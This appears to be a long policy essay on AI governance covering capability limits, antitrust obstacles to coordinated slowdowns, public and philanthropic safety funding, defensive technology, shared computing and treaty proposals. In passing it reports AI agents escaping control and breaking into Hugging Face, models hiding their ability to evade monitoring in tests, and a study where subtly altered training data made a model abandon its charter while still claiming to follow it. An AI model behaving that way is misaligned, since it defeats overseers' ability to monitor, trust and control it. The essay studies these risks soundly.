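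Pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns afterward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

A company could also evade the limit by deliberately changing its training method in ways that raise the loss without weakening the model. It would give up almost nothing by doing so. Companies normally compete to report good scores, but a limit would give them a reason to report bad ones.

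Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't behave as people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a badly chosen limit could make models more dangerous at the same level of capability.

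He would keep loss as one measure and also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic had already proposed some related measures in September. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

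These measures are closer to the dangers but harder to define. Two honest teams could easily disagree about what share of a research project an AI performed, and a model that is good at evading monitoring might also hide that ability in a test. A workable limit would probably need several measures and outside evaluators to check them, which would be hard to agree on without a standards committee or a similar body.

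### The antitrust limit

American antitrust law generally allows a company to decide on its own to slow down. But it forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and customers who sue over such an agreement and win can collect three times their losses.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that the public replies to the essay formed an agreement to develop AI more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the July statement by AI company employees. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

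In a hypothetical case where 10 million subscribers each pay $240 a year and a slowdown reduces the value of their subscriptions by 5 per cent, they lose $120 million a year, and the damages could be three times that, or $360 million. The companies could afford that, but the risk of many such cases may make their lawyers cautious about any meeting on the subject.

The plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement looks weak, since four executives can praise the same idea in public without having promised each other anything. A signed limit on capability would be stronger evidence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous, and developers who agreed to slow down for safety would be making a similar argument.

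Amodei anticipated the problem. He suggested in his essay that the US government mediate talks between developers or "at least enable" them, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill.

The idea has met a good deal of suspicion. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies sought a broad exemption, and the administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in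 *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. The suspicion is reasonable, because a limit that the leading companies design could easily hurt their smaller rivals most.

Most of the companies' safety work may not need an antitrust exemption. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law permits more coordination than the debate suggests. Companies can, for instance, ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan. Sharing a warning about a security flaw or agreeing on how to report a test restricts competition very little, while agreeing to delay a product restricts it directly.

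In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts whether the law should treat an agreed slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but wanted clearer guidance from regulators (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *AI & Antitrust*, 2026). The panel is small and the Chamber chose it, so the result is weak evidence of what antitrust lawyers in general think. The request for guidance is understandable, though, because in December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their latest guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. They are working on new ones (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026).

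Companies could also ask the government to impose a limit on all of them. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs say they don't object to this. A legal limit would also bind developers that never signed an agreement. But on the day he signed the accord, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development.

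## The case for public funding of safety research, defensive technology and shared computing

A government that refuses to limit AI development can still pay for work that makes AI safer. Some people would start with funding because it doesn't need a new law or an agreement between competitors. The money can go to alignment research, technology that protects people from the misuse of AI, or computing for researchers outside the large companies.

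### Why companies pay for too little safety research

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. A published method for making AI models follow instructions is an example. Every developer can use it, including those that paid nothing towards it, and people who never use AI benefit if it prevents a disaster.

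Suppose a research project costs $1 million and prevents expected losses of $10 million, of which five AI companies would each bear $500,000 and the public the other $7.5 million. No company gains by paying for the project alone. The five would gain by sharing the cost, but each does better still if the other four pay. A government whose citizens would bear a fifth of the losses saves them $2 million, so it should fund the project even if no other country helps. A smaller country whose citizens would bear a twentieth saves them only $500,000, so it needs partners to share the cost.

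Companies pay for a good deal of alignment research because a model that does not follow instructions is hard to sell. Public money achieves little if it funds work that companies would have done anyway, and more if it funds work they have little to gain from, such as showing that a popular safety method fails. AISI's *Grants* asks applicants to one of its schemes for "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding", although applicants have an obvious reason to say that their research qualifies.

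### The Alignment Project

The largest public programme of this kind in Britain is the Alignment Project, which AISI launched on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. According to the government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, researchers could get grants of up to £1 million, a share of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and private investment if their work could become a business. The first partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Anthropic, the foundation Schmidt Sciences and two British public research funders. With these partners, the project was a small-group measure from the start, but AISI could have run a smaller version alone.

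OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and three private funders joined the UK's international coalition in February 2026, bringing its total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that AISI awarded the first 60 grants at the same time, to projects in eight countries.

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The 60 funded projects were about one in 13 of all applications and three in five of those shortlisted. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was £450,000. Funding the other 41 shortlisted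 proposals at the same rate would have cost about £18 million. Some of them may not have deserved funding, but the figure gives a rough idea of how much more money the field could have used.

The fund has two aims, according to AISI's *Our priority research areas*. One is to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to. The other is to design systems that don't try. AISI picked out three projects to show the range:

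- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to pursue as few goals of its own as possible, which should give it less reason to deceive anyone.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. One of their subjects is memory. A developer can make an AI system forget something on purpose, so an AI negotiator could, for example, erase a confidential price after a deal falls through. A human negotiator can't do that.
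- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are working on the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible models the usual procedures will produce. Theirs is designed so that the outcome follows a known probability distribution, and they will test whether this lets developers steer training towards safer models.

These were plans when AISI announced the grants in February. One group with funding from the Alignment Project has since published a substantial result. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that developers hope will make models behave well in situations their training examples don't cover. Before a model learns to act as an assistant, it trains on many documents that describe the principles it should follow.

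The researchers invented a trading world in which a model decides which ship to send on each voyage. They trained it on documents about a charter of rules, and then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most profit led to the same choice. When they tested it on cases where the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When they repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, changed to favour profit, the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. It endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

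Baines and colleagues worked in a fictional setting with openly available models, and they accept that frontier companies may use better versions of the method. But public funding is supposed to produce this sort of research, because a company that relies on the method has less reason to fund the research, and every developer can learn from it.

### What happened to the second round

In February the government expected a second round of grants to open in summer 2026. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to run further academic grant programmes.

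AISI hasn't replaced the programme with anything of the same size. Its Challenge Fund, which gives £50,000 to £200,000 per project, opened in March 2025, before the Alignment Project existed. It covers a wider range of subjects, such as criminal misuse and the safety of AI in hospitals and energy grids, and it normally pays researchers only after they reach agreed milestones. A small nonprofit might struggle to hire anyone on those terms. Some of the extra £120 million promised to AISI in October could pay for new grants, but HM Treasury didn't mention any.

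A gap between funding rounds can do lasting damage, because universities often employ researchers on contracts tied to a single grant, and an alignment researcher whose contract ends can usually get a much better-paid job at an AI company.

### Foundations and their money

Foundations supported alignment research before most governments did. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* in Transformer, a news outlet whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving. The £15 million AISI started with, worth about $20 million, was therefore a large addition.

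Some later sums have been bigger. They are for particular programmes or grants, so they don't show each foundation's total giving.

- Coefficient Giving planned to spend about $40 million through one call for technical safety research in early 2025. It also funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. Redwood's grant is worth $36 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.
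- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, most of it for work on AI.
- Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for research on the science of AI safety in 2025.
- The Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures expected to give about $10 million in 2026 for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, according to Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*.

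Philanthropists may give far more in future. Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of theirs. Most of this money will probably go to health, education and other causes. But just 1 per cent of Berger's figure would provide $400 million a year for technical alignment research, about 33 times what Coefficient Giving spent on it in 2024.

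### What company money does to independence

After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company brought in Redwood to help investigate. Stan points out that outside scrutiny of AI companies is therefore coming to depend on how much those companies are worth. If a critical report lowers the price of AI shares by 5 per cent, a donor with $10 billion in them loses $500 million, nearly 14 times Redwood's grant. The donor may never mention this, and the researchers may not care, but a foundation can remove the conflict of interest by selling the shares before making grants.

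Direct company money raises a similar worry. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. The company said its contribution would not influence which projects were chosen, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, and AISI ran the selection. The common fund is a safeguard, like the pooled funding proposed for evaluators. The funded researchers also have less power over OpenAI than an auditor would, since they don't decide whether its next model is safe to release.

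The work by Baines and colleagues is a small piece of evidence that the safeguard works. Anthropic backs the fund and has published research in favour of training models on documents about their principles, yet the fund supported their study, which casts doubt on how well such training holds up.

Companies could still influence the fund by leaving it. If OpenAI didn't contribute to another round, AISI would have to find £5.6 million elsewhere or make about 12 fewer average grants, and its managers know this when they choose which subjects to invite proposals on. The fund's advisers include a researcher at Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, a professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Bengio is also an adviser, and LawZero received a grant. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field with so few experts, but they make strict conflict-of-interest rules important.

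AI developers and foundations set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million for outside research, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One grant paid SecureBio to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Governments can offer researchers money without commercial ties, although ministers also have projects they would prefer not to see criticised. Researchers with several kinds of funder are freer to publish work that one funder dislikes.

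### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Alignment research won't help if someone deliberately uses an obedient model to do harm. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responds to this problem in the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, arguing that technologies differ in whether they make it easier to attack or to defend. In Buterin's view, where defence is easy, people can protect themselves instead of having to choose between constant danger and a powerful authority that watches everybody. One of Buterin's examples is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent and govern itself locally.

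Buterin therefore wants funders to speed up defensive technologies in particular, an approach he calls d/acc, short for defensive (or decentralised) acceleration. Examples include vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, software that can be mathematically proven free of certain errors, and tools that help readers judge whether a claim is true. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed something similar in 2002 under the name "differential technological development", which also involves delaying dangerous technologies.

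Defensive technology suits a country that wants to start alone. An air filter in a hospital removes a virus whether or not China has signed a treaty. The country doesn't have to identify the developer whose AI model helped design the virus, or persuade that developer to cooperate. The filter also works against natural diseases.

But Buterin doesn't think defence is enough if superintelligence arrives soon. In a follow-up in January 2025, he supported legal liability for harm from AI and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The second measure would need broad international agreement.

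### When the same tool helps both sides

Many of the most useful defensive tools also help attackers. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software for engineers to repair can find the same flaws for criminals. AI that designs vaccines may need to predict how a virus would escape them, and someone making a weapon would want the same predictions.

A simple calculation shows how this can work out for software. Suppose a program has 10 flaws. An attacker finds each one with probability *a*, and the defender finds and repairs each one first with probability *d*. If all these chances are independent, the attacker ends up with at least one usable flaw with probability

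1 − [1 − *a*(1 − *d*)]¹⁰

When attackers and defenders share a tool, improving it can first make attacks more likely to succeed, then much less likely. If *a* and *d* are both 10 per cent, the attacker succeeds 61 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent each, the attacker's chance rises to 94 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it falls to about 9 per cent, because hardly any flaws remain for the attacker to use.

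Getting the tool to defenders first helps a great deal in the dangerous middle period. If *d* reaches 90 per cent while *a* is still 50 per cent, the attacker succeeds 40 per cent of the time instead of 94. This supports paying defenders to use the best tools early and paying engineers to make the repairs, since *d* counts only flaws that somebody has fixed. A better way to find flaws does not help a small clinic if nobody updates its computers.

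It may also be possible to improve a model's defensive skills without improving its offensive skills as much. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, suggests in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) that detecting attacks and strengthening systems may help defenders more, while exploiting flaws and evading detection help attackers more. It offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in credits for safety work, and invites them to try training models in the defensive skills while improving the others as little as possible. It is too early to rely on this, because a model needs to understand an attack quite well to recognise it.

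### Britain's biosecurity and cyber programmes

The British government announced several defensive programmes in October 2026, and HM Treasury gives the amounts.

| Programme | Public money | What it is meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments |
| Other biosecurity work | £65 million | Improve monitoring for disease and develop treatments and vaccines for the pathogens that matter most |
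| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Use AI agents to improve cyber defences; includes £25 million for British AI and security innovators |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |

The total is £295 million, about 11 times the Alignment Project's budget. Defensive technology is probably easier to justify to a finance ministry than alignment research, because more of the benefit stays in the country that pays.

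The laboratory will be an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). It will work with the national agencies for human and animal health and with defence scientists. OpenAI is contributing £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic is contributing up to £100 million in credits and technical help. Both companies will also give the laboratory access to models. Credits are worth less than cash because the laboratory can't pay a biologist with them, and they cost the companies less than their listed price.

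Early detection is the safer of the laboratory's two main tasks, since a system that spots an unfamiliar virus in sewage is of little use to an attacker. It can also be very valuable. If cases of a new disease double every three days, a warning 12 days earlier lets officials act when there are a sixteenth as many cases. Vaccine design is easier to misuse, so the laboratory will need to control who can use its tools and what it publishes.

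The cyber programmes build on two pilots in which government staff used frontier models for defence. The pilots helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). This is a promising start, though the number doesn't show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used. The Cyber Shield money will also pay for planning a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies could try out AI agents that defend infrastructure. An agent with permission to change a power company's systems could cause a blackout by mistake, so it makes sense to start with a sandbox.

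### Why outside researchers need shared computing

Researchers can study a chatbot from the outside with an ordinary laptop, but to learn how training changes a model, they have to train one, which requires many advanced chips at once. The largest model in the study by Baines and colleagues has about 110 billion parameters, or weights. Standard methods for training all of them need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1.76 terabytes, to hold the weights and the figures used to adjust them. A common type of AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so training this model takes at least 22 chips, without counting the memory needed to process text.

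Chips usually come in machines of eight, so the researchers would need three machines, or 24 chips. At $2.50 per chip per hour, a week costs about $10,000. A careful study may need 50 such runs to compare methods and repeat the important runs, which comes to about $500,000. That would use most of an average Alignment Project grant and leave little for salaries.

A shared computing facility buys or borrows chips and lets researchers apply for time on them. The main American scheme is the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers describe their project and the computing it needs. If reviewers approve the project, the researchers get time on a supercomputer or credits from one of the companies. The first call for proposals gave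 priority to safe and trustworthy AI, including work on testing models and understanding how they produce their answers.

A government task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on the full resource over six years, but the pilot depends on existing budgets and donations. In June 2026 a House committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to establish the resource in law. Even if Congress passes the bill, the resource will need money every year, as CAISSI will.

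California has its own plan, called CalCompute. SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI transparency, set up a group to design a public computing cluster, preferably at the University of California, and to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The group's work depends on funding from the legislature, and building the cluster will take much more money.

By October 2025 the European Union had chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with training and technical advice. Start-ups and small companies can use them free for research and development. They can apply through a quick route for up to 50,000 chip-hours, enough to run 24 chips for about 12 weeks. Larger projects go through a more demanding application.

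These facilities are small compared with what the companies have:

| Cluster | Approximate size | Users |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource pilot, 2024 | Equivalent to 5,000 advanced chips | American researchers and teachers |
| JUPITER, Germany, 2025 | 24,000 chips | European scientists and some companies |
| CalCompute | Not built | Planned for public-interest research |
| xAI's Colossus, 2025 | 200,000 chips | One company |

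If 400 projects shared the American pilot equally, each would have between 12 and 13 chips, about half the number needed in the example. JUPITER is much larger, but climate scientists, physicists and others use it too. Companies have also built bigger clusters since 2025, so a public facility can't match them. It can still support research on models of moderate size, which is enough for many experiments on how safety training works. Private organisations add a little more support. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, offers grants, office space and computing at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, according to *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*.

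### Does it speed up AI as well?

People who worry that AI is advancing too fast have a good reason to object to shared computing. Most users of a general facility won't be working on safety, and the European programme exists largely to make European companies more competitive. If a tenth of the time on a $100 million cluster goes to safety research, the public has spent $10 million on safety research and $90 million on other work.

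A public cluster adds too little computing power to make much difference to a frontier model, as critics often point out, but new ideas can come from small experiments. In 2022, researchers at Stanford published FlashAttention, a way to run a central step in language models faster and with less memory. Developers soon adopted it widely. A university group with more chips might find the next such method sooner.

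Alignment grants carry some of the same risk. For example, Silverstein and Ganguli's project will also test whether a technical change can make training faster and improve performance, according to AISI. If the change does, companies may adopt it for those gains, whether or not it makes their models safer.

A government that mainly wants to reduce the danger from AI would do better to attach computing to safety grants, as the Alignment Project did with its Amazon credits, or to reserve a fixed share of a public cluster for safety work. If it also wants better medical research and less dependence on a few companies, it has good reasons to build a general facility, but it should count only a small part of the cost as AI safety and the rest as science or industrial policy.

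## Critics who want less government and critics who want binding limits first

Most early measures leave companies free to build what they like. Some critics think even these measures are too much government, while others think only a binding limit on development can prevent a disaster.

### Permissionless innovation

Supporters of permissionless innovation think people should be free to try out new technologies without asking the government first. They make an exception for a technology that poses a "concrete, near-term threat", as R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* puts it. Otherwise they want targeted laws to deal with specific abuses.

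Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued before a House subcommittee in May 2025 that existing laws on consumer protection, civil rights and defective products can already deal with harm from AI. The attorney general of Massachusetts, for example, had said in 2024 that such state laws apply to AI as they would to anything else.

This works well when a bank's software wrongly refuses someone a loan, because the victim can complain and a court can make the bank pay, but it works badly for a catastrophe, because no company could compensate all the victims. Releasing a dangerous model may also break no law, as Winter and Bullock pointed out about Claude Mythos Preview.

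Thierer also thinks legislators misjudge new technology. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a major AI law in 2024 and a year later wanted a special legislative session to fix it. Polis had complained that the law would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI".

Such rules also favour large companies, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If following a law costs $300,000 a year, a start-up with $3 million in revenue spends 10 per cent of it on compliance, while a company with $30 billion spends 0.001 per cent. Thierer asked the subcommittee to imagine someone starting a company in a garage and facing hundreds of different definitions and duties. By then, American legislators had introduced over 1,000 AI bills in less than five months.

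The argument is strong against broad laws like Colorado's but weaker against SB 53, whose main duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

### Nuclear power as evidence

In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer calls nuclear power "the ultimate example" of an industry that excessive caution destroyed. Winter and Bullock, who want more preparation than Thierer does, largely agree about the damage. They think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear power would have prevented.

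That number is plausible. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. A widely used estimate for European coal plants is 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly all from air pollution, so a reactor that replaces coal saves about 200 lives a year. Fifty such reactors would save about 300,000 lives over 30 years.

But regulation was only one cause of the industry's decline. American utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, when growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. Nuclear power still supplies nearly a fifth of American electricity. In France, where a state-owned company built most of the reactors to a few standard designs, it supplies about two-thirds. The French case suggests that a government can be heavily involved without ruining the industry if its rules are predictable.

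The lesson that applies best to AI is that the harm caution does is easy to miss. Nobody can name the patients who die because a medicine arrived five years late. But engineers could estimate a reactor's danger from its design and years of operating records, and even a severe accident did most of its damage in one region. Regulators have no operating records for superintelligence, and a model can spread around the world in hours.

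### The early internet as evidence

Thierer credits the policies of the 1990s with the success of the American digital economy, which by 2022 had over $4 trillion in gross output and 8.9 million jobs. The American government largely left the early internet alone, and Winter and Bullock think this approach looks better in hindsight than its attempt to regulate home taping.

Thierer contrasts this success with Europe, which in his view ruined its own digital industry with regulation. The timing doesn't fit this account very well, because the EU's strict privacy law, the GDPR, took effect only in 2018, when Google, Amazon and Facebook were already dominant. In 2000 the EU had protected internet companies from liability for their users' content, much as the United States had. Europe also had less venture capital and a market divided by language, so regulation can explain only part of the gap.

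The internet's early problems mostly grew slowly enough for people to fix them after they appeared. The two camps disagree about whether the same will be true of AI.

The US government also intervened in parts of the internet. For much of the 1990s it treated strong encryption as a weapon, so American companies shipped deliberately weakened web browsers abroad. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak encryption, which let attackers break into supposedly secure connections.

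### If regulation comes anyway

The encryption rules support both Thierer's distrust of regulators and Winter and Bullock's reply to it. Winter and Bullock argue that governments will regulate a technology with major military uses, whatever libertarians prefer. Few people who regret the rules on nuclear power stations would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If officials are going to intervene eventually, everyone benefits if they do it competently.

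Events in 2026 support the prediction, although the president favours light regulation. In June, after the takedown of an Anthropic model, Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute objected to an "escalation of government intervention" (R Street Institute, *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, 2026). Thierer said the administration's priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic" (R Street Institute, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026).

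Better-trained officials would not have helped much if the motive was political. Winter and Bullock's reply therefore answers the fear of clumsy regulation better than the fear that new tools will be misused.

Thierer accepts some precaution, and sees better grounds for it when harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". Human extinction would be irreversible and catastrophic, but many experts put the chance of it at around 10 per cent, which is not "highly probable". People who want binding limits think a 10 per cent chance of extinction is far too great a risk.

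### The case for binding limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has drafted the most detailed treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. They propose stopping its development, possibly for decades, until researchers have a record of solving such safety problems.

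Scher and colleagues don't think a halt by one country would be enough. They estimated in November 2025 that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China halted together, without enforcement elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

Voluntary restraint has the same weakness inside a country, because it fails if one leading company abandons it. If five companies each have an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping their promise in any given year, the chance that all five are still keeping it after three years is 21 per cent. Scher and colleagues cite Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the AI race partly because it would happen without him.

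Testing doesn't remove the danger either, because a model has to exist before anyone can evaluate it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a follow-up to a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, takes its main evidence from the events of the past summer. AI agents began escaping control inside OpenAI in May, well before the July attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't begin to explain what had happened until the end of July.

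Scher and colleagues therefore want developers to stop before they train a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. The events of the summer suggest that governments may already need some of that monitoring.

### What the treaty would forbid

The United States and China would lead the coalition and jointly control its governing council. The draft measures training by the number of arithmetical operations it takes:

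| Training or hardware | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Forbidden |
| Any training above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| More than 16 advanced chips together (about $500,000 in 2025) | Only in a monitored facility |

These limits are strict. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than ten times the maximum, and DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much as the limits allow. People could still use existing models that are safe.

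The treaty would also restrict research. Better methods have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. If that continued, in about two and a half years a single chip could do what now takes 16, and inspectors would have to watch ordinary offices and homes. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the treaty enforceable.

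A country that broke the rules would face sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military attacks. Even a country that left the treaty would remain subject to them, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) and the full draft. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would sacrifice some benefits of AI, give up the American lead and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. That reply is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon, and a libertarian who doesn't will see the surveillance and little benefit.

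### Binding limits in one country

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would start with domestic limits. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The government would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence worldwide.

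Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it had little chance in the Republican Congress. Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked it in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), warning of damage to growth, national security and free speech. They noted that Sanders also wants to fund public programmes from the profits of the industry he would restrain.

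The bill's definition of superintelligence is a problem even for supporters of the bill, because it includes any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some existing models arguably can.

WeMove Europe's petition *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) asks the EU to lead efforts towards a temporary pause until governments have drafted a global treaty. Companies would have to prove to independent evaluators that their most powerful systems are safe before building or releasing them. That would require far more evaluators than exist today. It would also require better methods, because nobody can test a model before it is built.

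Supporters of a pause disagree about whether anyone should stop alone. The writer Scott Alexander wants a global pause but opposes urging companies and countries to stop regardless of what their rivals do. He fears this advice would remove careful people from the leading companies, and a good outcome may depend on them if no global pause happens. Mowshowitz replies in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that reasonable versions of the advice probably help whether or not there is a global pause.

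*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a compromise in which a company would stop work on new capabilities, move its staff to safety and products, and resume if nobody followed. In the earlier invented example, a lone halt needed a 29 per cent chance of bringing in the others to be worthwhile. If a short trial pause lost 1 instead of 8, the required chance would fall to about 5 per cent. Irving concedes that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following.

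### The false-reassurance objection

Small steps could also make binding limits less likely. Legislators who have passed a transparency law may feel that they have dealt with AI, and the public may assume that a model is safe because a government institute tested it. Cotra objects to calling today's checks "auditing" for a related reason.

The history of nuclear testing offers some support. In 1963, after years of public alarm about radioactive fallout, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The alarm faded, but the Americans and Soviets kept testing underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed only in 1996 and is still not in force. But the partial ban ended most of the fallout and may have built some of the trust behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

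Some invented figures show when the objection would be decisive. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent without a treaty and 2 per cent with one, and a treaty has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding. The overall risk is then 8.4 per cent. Now suppose early measures cut the no-treaty risk to 9.5 per cent. The overall risk would fall to 8 per cent if the treaty's chances stayed the same, and to about 7.6 per cent if they rose to 25 per cent. The measures would do more harm than good if they reduced the treaty's chances below about 15 per cent.

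MIRI itself doesn't consider small steps counterproductive. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* distinguishes laws that would address the core problem from easier ones that could serve as "stepping stones".

### The precautionary principle

Many arguments for binding limits rest on the precautionary principle. Its extreme form forbids any action that might endanger the public until whoever proposes it proves it is safe. Winter and Bullock call this bad policy because it ignores the harm that the prohibition might do. They object less to the EU's version, which weighs the drawbacks of acting against those of not acting.

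A third version applies only to catastrophes so large that even a small chance of one outweighs any ordinary benefit. Grace (2026) argues along these lines in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calling the stakes of regulating AI too much "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little. Grace also thinks society would be unlikely to forget to restart a technology as useful as AI, whereas extinction is permanent.

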